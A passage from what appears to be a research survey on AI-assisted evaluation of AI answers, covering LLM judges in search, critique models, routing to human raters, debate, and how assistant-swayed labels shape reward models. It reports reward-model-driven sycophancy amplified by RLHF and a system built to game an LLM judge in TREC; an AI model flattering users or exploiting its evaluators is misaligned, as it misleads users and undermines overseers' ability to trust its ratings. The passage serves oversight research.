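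The reason models share errors is less clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and similar training, but its data cannot separate them. Disagreement among the human raters may also contribute, in which case some shared "errors" reflect doubtful gold labels.

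Even so, disagreement between models can help identify answers that people also disagree about. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two language models judged answers to riddles from many cultures and agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. People disagreed about 27% of the answers on which the models disagreed, more than eight times the rate for the other answers. Agreement between the models was less trustworthy because they shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each model also rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one.

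People and AI systems can also share a bias. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quality-control method that allows for this, and describes a rater who prefers the longer of two answers. If the next rater, human or AI, also favors long answers, they will agree with the first rater whether or not the first was right.

Their analysis of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs for testing AI judges, shows how little a second opinion can add. In the deliberately misleading part of the set, later AI judgments supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, one supporting judgment should raise a team's confidence in the initial choice from 50% to only 50.1%. But a team might assume that later judgments support right choices 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. Its confidence would then rise from 50% to 80% after one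 supporting judgment and to 98% after three.

Yang and colleagues also gave AI judges a misleading note, which works much like a wrong suggestion. One claim stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published that day, so the correct label was "refuted", but the note gave the date as September 22. Two judgments that used the note supported the claim. Another model, which looked up the evidence without seeing the note, gave the correct label.

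### Search engines that one model both ranks and judges

In search, a single language model can rank documents, judge the ranking and advise the people who check it. Developers traditionally evaluate a search engine by having people judge the relevance of the documents it returns for a set of queries. Language models now do much of this judging, including for Microsoft's Bing.

Ranking and judging are almost the same task, since both estimate how relevant a document is to a query. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with BM25, an older ranking method based on matching words. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top ten, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept the result. The circularity is easier to miss with a language model, because its judgments resemble a person's.

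Dietz and colleagues demonstrated the problem on systems from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They reordered each system's results with Umbrela, a language-model judge, and scored the new rankings from 0 to 1, giving more credit when relevant documents came first. Twelve of the systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's judgments but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human judgments. The two sets of judgments differed on which system was better for 18% of the pairs, more than twice the share before the reordering.

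The reordering did improve the systems according to the human judges, so Umbrela's judgments are useful and a developer can sensibly build them into a search engine. The developer then needs a way other than Umbrela to measure how much the search engine has improved.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found what looks like a strong bias in a language-model judge towards rankings made by language models. They compared these rankings with an ideal one, which ordered the retrieved documents by their human relevance labels. On one set of queries, the ideal ranking scored 0.892 by human labels and the best language-model ranking scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ideal ranking scored 0.864 and the language-model ranking scored 0.947.

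Part of the reversal arises because the human scoring was circular too. The researchers scored the ideal ranking with the same human labels they had used to build it. BM25 is a fairer comparison because it used neither human labels nor a language model. The best language-model ranking beat BM25 by 0.24 according to both the human labels and Gemini. The experiment clearly shows that Gemini and the human judges had different ideas of relevance, but it is weaker evidence that Gemini is unfair to every other kind of ranking. Balog and colleagues also found no sign that Gemini preferred documents that another Gemini model had rewritten.

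Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested the circularity more directly by having each of eight re-rankers, models that reorder search results, judge the rankings of all eight. As expected, the re-rankers rated their own rankings highest, since each puts first whatever it considers most relevant. They rated rankings from their own model family next highest. This is more worrying, because a developer who avoids using the same model as ranker and judge may still choose a related one. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, published 42 sets of relevance labels from language models, partly so that other researchers could study such biases.

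There is still a good case for using language models as judges. Balog and colleagues cite studies in which the models ranked a varied collection of search systems much as people did, and work at Bing in which they matched feedback from real searchers substantially better than outside human judges did. But the models were less reliable at telling the best systems apart, and developers who know the judge can exploit it. Two researchers built a system to do this, and it came fifth in a TREC evaluation when a language model judged it and 28th when people did.

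Human judges are a safeguard only if they don't start from the model's labels. Dietz and colleagues warn of a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people approve those labels without much scrutiny. If the human judges had seen Umbrela's labels first, the twelve systems would probably have scored between 0.7 and 0.95, and closer to 0.95 the more readily the judges accepted them. The gap that exposed the problem would have shrunk, and the evaluation would have seemed more trustworthy because people had taken part.

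## Which kinds of AI help improve judgments of AI answers

An AI assistant can help a rater judge a chatbot's answer by pointing out flaws, looking up evidence, giving a verdict or arguing for both sides. Researchers have compared these kinds of help using answers whose faults they already knew. Raters tend to gain more from help finding flaws or evidence than from a verdict, but this depends on how often the assistant is right and how good the raters are without it.

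### Critiques of summaries and code

An early OpenAI study of AI critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a short summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some raters worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a language model and could click on one to adopt it as their own.

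Raters who saw the model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than raters without help, and spent about as long on each summary. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

Raters may have listed more flaws partly because they adopted false critiques. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged whether each listed flaw was real, and accepted a similar share from raters with critiques (71%) and without (73%). Raters with critiques listed more real flaws per summary (0.96 instead of 0.62), but also more false ones (about 0.4 instead of 0.2).

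The critiques also lowered raters' average score for summaries written by the model, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of this drop was presumably deserved, because raters had missed real flaws. Translators similarly gave lower scores when they started from an AI's error marks.

For RLHF, however, raters usually choose the better of two answers, and finding more flaws in both may not help them choose. Saunders and colleagues had tried this task first, measuring accuracy against the combined choices of five unaided raters. Critiques written by people made a single rater's choices significantly more accurate, while the model's critiques brought only small improvements that could have been due to chance.

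The model also sometimes seemed to detect that a summary was flawed without producing a critique that identified the flaw. A rater who receives no serious critique therefore can't conclude that the model detected no flaws.

McAleese and colleagues later tested a stronger model, CriticGPT, which was trained specifically to critique computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. This requirement biased the test somewhat against AI critics, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without AI help.

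The researchers also used code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself and that earlier raters had caught. Contractors compared critiques of this code without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided contractor's in 63% of comparisons, and they preferred a critique that a contractor wrote with CriticGPT's help to an unaided contractor's in 60%.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing mistakes. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those by contractors working alone.

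The researchers could also reduce CriticGPT's false claims without human help by setting it to write shorter critiques, but it then missed more real problems. When the critiques were equally complete, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. The contractors helped by filtering out false claims, even though CriticGPT was better than they were at finding bugs.

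CriticGPT could find problems in answers that had already passed a human check. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly low score only 6% of the time.

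That comparison somewhat overstates how well CriticGPT did. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and the critique may have led some reviewers to be too harsh. But most of the answers were not code, so CriticGPT was finding problems well outside the area it was trained for.

AI critiques made no significant difference when contractors had to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running the code. The researchers suspect that they gave the critic too little computing power. They had generated many solutions to get a correct one, but the critic made only one attempt at each critique.

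So neither project showed that model-written critiques lead to better preference labels. McAleese and colleagues assumed, rather than tested, that catching more bugs would improve training, because comparing models trained with and without the critiques would have cost too much. They acknowledged that critic models might remove some human biases but add consistent biases of their own.

### Sending raters only the sentences the AI is unsure about

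Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* measured the accuracy of raters' judgments directly. Its test set contained 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, and raters judged whether each was factually accurate. The gold labels were the majority verdicts of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

They also built an AI fact-checker, which split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what these showed and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors. The most common verdict in the remaining runs became the final one, and the share of those runs that produced it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 24 of 40 remaining runs produced the verdict "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

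The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Crowd workers who researched the sentences online were right 75.1% of the time on average. Taking a majority vote among them raised this to 80.6% or 84.7% (the paper gives both figures), still below the AI's accuracy.

The raters were more accurate than the AI when the AI's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. The researchers then used the raters' vote on these 280 sentences and the AI's judgment on the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, better than the AI or the raters alone.

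The gain is easy to calculate. If s is the share of items that go to raters, h is the raters' accuracy on those items and a is the AI's accuracy on them, then

gain over the AI alone = s(h − a)

Raters saw only the 280 of 1,918 sentences (14.6%) on which the AI was not confident. They judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI, so overall accuracy rose by 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points. Even perfect raters would have raised it only to about 93.5%, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in sentences where it was confident, which raters didn't see. Raising the confidence cutoff would show raters more of these errors, but raters would also misjudge many sentences that the AI had judged correctly.

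The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may have exaggerated it. But they also found improvements across a range of cutoffs below 74%, so the gain does not depend on that exact cutoff. The method requires an AI whose confidence reflects its accuracy, which a developer can't assume.

People with access to a chatbot may do something similar without a system to route the questions. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and others, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the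 model on the rest. If so, the advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

### Evidence or a verdict

The DeepMind researchers then tested whether the AI could help raters with the sentences where its confidence was low. This was a hard test, because raters already did better than the AI on those sentences. The study used ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, which could include its search results, the quotes it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. The tenth group saw two complete outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

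The table shows average individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The figure of about 45% is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

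Evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when it was right, but caused severe over-reliance when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not solve the problem, even though raters should have been able to see that the confidence was low. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them several times that its output could mislead them.

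Raters were more likely to be swayed by a correct verdict than by a wrong one. When the AI was right, the full display without confidence corrected about half of the raters who would otherwise have been wrong. When the AI was wrong, the same display misled about a quarter of those who would otherwise have been right. But the AI was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, so the two effects nearly canceled out.

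The verdicts would have been more useful if the AI had been more accurate. If raters responded in the same way, they would do better with verdicts than with evidence alone once the AI was right on about 74% of the sentences. If it was right on 90%, raters would be right about 82% of the time with verdicts and 78% with evidence alone. Some other displays did work better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI alone was more accurate than assisted raters on those sentences, so there was little reason to ask raters about them. That leaves raters with the sentences where the AI is less confident and its verdicts are most likely to mislead them.

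Evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. This result is not especially strong, because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group, and one might have seemed to improve accuracy by chance. Evidence was also not significantly better than most of the other forms of help.

Search results alone hardly helped: accuracy was 68.7%, so the AI's selection of relevant quotes seems to have mattered. Every form of help made raters slower, and evidence was among the slowest. In a separate experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on verdicts, and among raters offered it, the advantage of evidence over no help was no longer significant.

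*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that evidence helped people more than an AI explanation did. People checked AI answers against a reference document. Some had the full document, some had passages a search tool had picked from it, and some had an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages were about as accurate as those with the full document, and faster. People with the AI explanation were also quick, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

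It is less clear whether the verdict or the explanation causes more of the harm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which all participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty. Adding explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the evidence to recognize explanations that were persuasive but misleading. In the DeepMind study, a verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, but a verdict with evidence and reasoning did. The safest reading is that evidence helps raters and a verdict can undo some of that benefit.

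### Research after seeing the AI's answer

Evidence may help raters less if they look for it after seeing a verdict. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. By the end, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

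The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and a rater who confirms one of them may take that as support for the whole answer.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation, a question might be about the exact meaning of a word. The list did not help, as freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

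Ten people answered the same questions by searching the web without AI help, and they were also right 73% of the time. Their individual accuracy ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that GPT-4's answers made the freelancers less accurate, but the answers did not clearly help them either.

In the DeepMind experiment, raters who saw only evidence did not know the AI's verdict, so they had no conclusion to confirm. The AI's choice of quotes could still have influenced them, because the evidence came from a run that had reached its final verdict. Even so, when the verdict was wrong, raters did slightly better with this evidence than without it. The researchers suggest that the AI sometimes found useful information but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

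### Why evidence stopped helping experienced raters

The DeepMind researchers combined evidence with routing by collecting more ratings from people who saw the evidence. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the majority vote was now right 84.5% of the time. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

However, the two results came from different points in the study. The unaided raters had worked in the first wave, while the later experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before. Many raters in the later experiment had more practice, which could have improved their accuracy even without the evidence.

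A later wave of experiments made the comparison fairer by testing raters with and without help in the same period. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Combining their majority votes with routing gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, almost the same as the 90.5% achieved with evidence. Practice could therefore explain much of the earlier two-point gain.

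The full display of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made raters less accurate. On the uncertain sentences, individual raters were right 70.0% of the time with it and 74.1% without it. Better raters make fewer mistakes that an AI can correct, and more correct judgments that a wrong verdict can turn into mistakes. This would explain why verdicts no longer helped, though it may not explain the whole four-point loss.

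The crowd workers in each wave came from the same pool but weren't exactly the same people, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. Less able or less interested workers could have dropped out. Either way, if a project's raters improve, it can't rely on a test of the assistant done a few months earlier. A better assistant would also change the results, and the fact-checker in this study used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

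### Debates between two AI systems

Some researchers hope to avoid over-reliance through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Irving and others, who first proposed the method, argued that a false claim should be harder to defend than to refute. If so, a judge who knows less than the debaters can still recognize the better case.

The DeepMind study tested a simple version of this in its tenth group, where raters saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below the 67.3% for raters without help. They did not over-rely on the AI when its own verdict was wrong, but they were also no more accurate than raters without help when it was right.

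Both results could have the same cause. Raters who see two opposite verdicts aren't told which one the AI reached more often, so they can't simply defer to the AI. This makes a wrong verdict less likely to mislead them, but it also limits how much a right one can help. They have to compare the arguments, which may have been almost equally convincing for these sentences. The AI's confidence was at most 62%, meaning at least 38% of its usable runs had reached the opposite verdict.

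The display was also twice as long as any other, and the researchers suspect that some raters ignored it. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for a given side. Raters could not ask questions or read replies, and an exchange that allowed this might work better.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate between AIs with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources debated for three rounds, and participants could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. In other sessions, participants talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one side, and their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

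The researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong side about half the time, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison with debate. This gives the right and wrong answers about equal support, but a real assistant would usually be right more often. Participants ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, their accuracy would match the 70.1% from the debates once the adviser was right about 70% of the time, and would exceed it if the adviser was right more often than that.

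Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on questions that a language model answered correctly 75% of the time. All participants could question the model freely, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. Neither group did better than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

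Reading both arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation, but it fits the idea that opposing arguments reduce over-reliance. It also suggests that debate could help people find an AI's errors even where it does not improve average accuracy.

A larger experiment with a newer model again found that debate helped more than a one-sided adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser.

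The people who read debates had more room to improve than those with the single adviser. They started well below 50%, the score expected from guessing, since each question had two possible answers. The adviser also argued for each side in separate runs, as in the COVID-19 experiment, so the comparison provides little evidence about an assistant that is usually right.

People did better still when the researchers combined their judgments. When members of small groups voted after reading the debate, with more confident people's votes counting for more, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion added no further benefit. In the experiment where people talked to one another after reading the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

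Developers could also have AI models judge the debates, which would be cheaper than hiring people. When Carro and colleagues tried this, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for a weaker judge to produce training labels for a stronger model. It also cites an analysis by Engels and others of four games, in which debate had the highest success rate of the methods compared, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

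## Whether reliance on AI leaves the independent judgment that training needs

An AI assistant that sways raters' preferences could also change how the next chatbot trained on those preferences behaves. This is more serious if training still needs people who judge for themselves, even though AI systems now judge many answers better than raters do.

### How an assistant's pick can reach the trained model

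An assistant that recommends one of two answers, A or B, adds a second influence on the rater's choice, which a small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula can represent:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + βs)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and r is the value the rater would give an answer without help. s is the assistant's pick, +1 for A and −1 for B, and β is how strongly that pick influences the rater.

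Suppose raters consider A worse than B by 0.5. On their own, they choose A 38% of the time. If the assistant picks A and β is 1, the total in the brackets rises from −0.5 to +0.5, and they choose A 62% of the time. A pull of this size is plausible because it moves as many raters in this example as an anchoring strength δ of 0.39, the value estimated from the Turbo parser's inflated score if anchoring caused all of the inflation.

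The reward model learns only from the raters' choices. To fit a share of 62%, it has to score A above B by 0.5, which reverses the raters' own order. Collecting more labels would make the wrong order look more certain without correcting it, because A's share would usually fall within ten percentage points of 62% in a sample of 100 choices and within one point in a sample of 10,000.

An error about one pair of answers does little harm by itself. Reward models are useful because they can score answers that no rater has seen, which they do using patterns in the text. If the assistant picked at random, it would pull half of the raters towards A and half towards B. They would choose A 40% of the time, and the reward model would still score A lower, though by 0.4 instead of 0.5. But if the assistant always picks the more confident of two answers, the reward model can detect that confidence in the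 text. It may then learn to give confident answers an extra point over hesitant ones, even on subjects where no rater saw a suggestion.

Training then pushes the model toward that extra point. The standard method penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behavior, and a setting λ controls the size of the penalty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows that at the ideal end point of training, an added reward of Δr multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(Δr/λ). If the model wrote A and B equally often at first and λ is 0.5, training on blind labels would cut A's share of the two to 27%, while training on assisted labels would raise it to 73%. With λ at 0.25, the shares would be 12% and 88%.

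The AI's pick can shift the reward model's scores even when only some raters see it. If one in five raters sees it, the model scores A 0.3 below the other answer instead of 0.5 below, and if half see it, the model scores the two equally.

This result is derived rather than measured. It assumes that the pull is equally strong for every rater and every pair of answers, which is surely false. The formula does give sensible results when one answer is clearly bad. If A were worse by 3 points, the same pull would raise its share only from 5% to 12%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar argument about raters who work under sustained stress, also as a hypothesis to test.

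### What experiments with reward models have found

No published experiment seems to have trained one reward model on blind labels and another on AI-assisted labels for the same answers, but several studies have tested some of the steps by which AI suggestions could affect a reward model.

It is fairly clear that a developer who influences raters also influences the reward function. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to judge behavior by a particular rule, then learned reward functions from their preferences. Reward functions learned from people taught one rule led to near-optimal behavior more often than those learned from people taught no rule. Another rule led to comparatively poor results. But the researchers taught these rules openly, whereas even the developer of an AI assistant may not know its preferences.

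A developer might also fail to notice that labels were wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of preferences after flipping some of the labels at random. With a tenth of the labels flipped, their accuracy at predicting preferences fell by less than one percentage point. The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller of two reward models and about 33% for the larger one.

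Flipping the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while flipping the 30% where the answers were furthest apart did much less damage. An AI assistant's suggestion probably also changes the most choices when the two answers are close.

Wu's random flips do not favor any particular kind of answer, so they can't show whether a reward model would learn an assistant's preferences. They probably also make the problem easier to detect than it would be in practice. If a developer tested a reward model on labels from the same assisted raters, predictions that reflected the assistant's influence would count as correct, and the model's measured accuracy might not fall at all.

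There is better evidence for the last part of the chain, from a biased reward to biased behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how chatbots tend to agree with a user's mistakes. They took many questions in which a user stated a wrong belief and, for each one, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

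The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. When there were more answers to choose from, the model endorsed the mistake more often on questions where the reward favored agreement, and corrected it more often on the others. Stronger optimization therefore exaggerated whichever tendency the reward already had. According to the theory, however, training has little to amplify if the model almost never shows the behavior to begin with.

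These experiments started from finished reward models, so they can't show how much of the bias came from raters. The bias was also toward the user's opinion, not an assistant's choice. Still, if raters tend to favor whatever agrees with a view they have just read, an assistant's verdict could sway them in the same way.

### Labels that can't expose the assistant's mistakes

A developer can learn of an assistant's mistake from assisted labels only if a rater objects to it. If raters accepted every suggestion, their labels would match the assistant's, and the developer would learn nothing new from them. Real raters object some of the time, but overall accuracy can rise while they catch fewer errors, so high average accuracy does not show that they object often enough.

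A mistake can also outlast the assistant that made it. Suppose a developer trains the next assistant on the labels in the example, where raters consider A worse than B by 0.5 but the assistant's pull toward A is 1. The new assistant learns that A is better by 0.5, picks A, and pulls the next group of raters the same way. If the pull were only 0.4, the labels would still favor B by 0.1, and the new assistant would correctly pick B. In this simple model, a mistake persists when the assistant's pull is stronger than the raters' own preference. Large mistakes therefore get corrected, but subtle ones can persist as long as each new assistant learns from raters influenced by the previous one.

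The situation is worse if the assistant is related to the model in training. AI systems share many errors, even when they come from different companies, so the assistant may approve the mistakes that the model tends to make. Because training rewards any answer that the assistant and its raters approve, it gradually shifts the model towards the mistakes they overlook.

Human judgment helps in training even if it is less accurate on average than AI judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people and AI systems have different weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit one kind of judge may still fail to fool the other. That advantage depends on people reaching their own conclusions, because a rater who defers to the assistant takes on its weaknesses.

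### Raters who use chatbots without saying so

Developers who ask for labels made without AI help may not get them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognize ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against records of what workers had typed or pasted. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

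That range comes from only 46 summaries, and the margins of error around it run from 20% to 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. In a larger follow-up the same summer, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, seemed to have used a chatbot. Asking workers not to use one and showing them the text as an image cut the estimate from 28% to 16% in a further group. Workers' own reports were unreliable, as only 11 of 31 people whom strict checks had identified as users admitted it.

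Newer estimates vary widely. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, either because the participants admitted using AI or because their copying and pasting suggested it. No one on Prolific admitted using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or running several accounts.

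Chatbot use on Prolific may be more common than the 8% suggests. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study in which 45% of Prolific participants showed behavior that could indicate chatbot use. Xu and Malkin treat this as an upper bound, because it includes people who only copied or pasted some text. Velutharambath and colleagues found that, among researchers who had crowdsourced written answers, those with more than five years of experience were more likely to report seeing chatbot-written ones. This suggests that less experienced researchers miss some.

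Chatbot use can change a study's results as well as the wording of the answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30% of the presumably human answers about how drone operators should treat personal data included a request to delete it, compared with 11% of the suspected chatbot answers. The suspected chatbot answers covered more themes but were more alike. Suspected chatbot users also did worse on a question that tested whether they had read the explanation, which a chatbot would have answered easily. Perhaps they used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without much thought.

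These studies all involved writing. No one seems to have measured how often raters secretly consult a chatbot before choosing between two answers, which would be harder to detect because a click leaves no text to check for signs of AI writing. Raters have more to gain from a chatbot when checking a long technical answer, which can take most of an hour, than when a task takes seconds.

When raters secretly use chatbots, the effect of open assistance also looks smaller than it is. If one in five supposedly blind raters had consulted a chatbot that picked A, the baseline for comparison with assisted raters would already include the chatbot's influence. Some projects avoid the secrecy by allowing chatbots. The protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2* forbids only complete reliance on them, and the paper still calls the result human annotation. That is reasonable as long as nobody later mistakes those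 labels for ones made without AI help.

### When the raters are the ones who are wrong

The argument against this concern is that independent judgments are of little use if they are wrong. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the AI was more accurate than a majority vote of crowd workers, and experts have the same problem on harder tasks.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and running its own code, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found that the original solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra had been right each time.

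If a developer had used the uncorrected solutions as a reward, training would have penalized correct physics. A rater who deferred to Astra on these problems would have given better labels than the specialists did. Automatic grading, which *TheoPhysEval* used, doesn't prevent such errors, because a program that compares numbers will mark correct answers wrong when the answer key is wrong.

Blind labels also become harder to use as the assistant improves. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, the rater alone is right 80% of the time and the assistant is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 260 comments, and the assistant is wrong on 80 of these, or 31%. If the assistant is instead right 99% of the time, they disagree on 206 comments, and it is wrong on only eight. A developer who rechecked every disagreement would then put nearly all of the effort into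 the rater's mistakes.

Developers also have other sources of feedback. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first assistant trained with AI feedback was trained on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. For mathematics and programming, *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes rewards that check whether an answer is correct or whether the code passes its tests. These rewards don't need a rater's opinion, but the paper notes that simple rules often can't capture more complex preferences.

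Reward models may not need human labels, even for ordinary conversation. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers had a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers without showing it any human labels. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality used in commercial products, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety, while the other was better at mathematics and code, possibly because the human labels were more reliable on questions with clear answers.

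*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model without preference labels for images. The model learns to prefer a picture's original web caption to an altered version of it. People wrote most of the web's captions, just as they wrote much of the text Claude learned from. Methods like this one reduce the need for new labels by drawing on judgments people have already expressed.

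Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from rules or models, because human raters are a likely source of the preference for flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* found that some biased features were unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected answers in a popular human preference dataset, so reward models could learn them. If human labels are already biased, an AI assistant could remove as much bias as it adds.

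### AI judges can be swayed too

Replacing raters with AI judges does not get rid of anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low score from a supposed earlier evaluation. The researchers had chosen that score at random, so it contained no information about the text.

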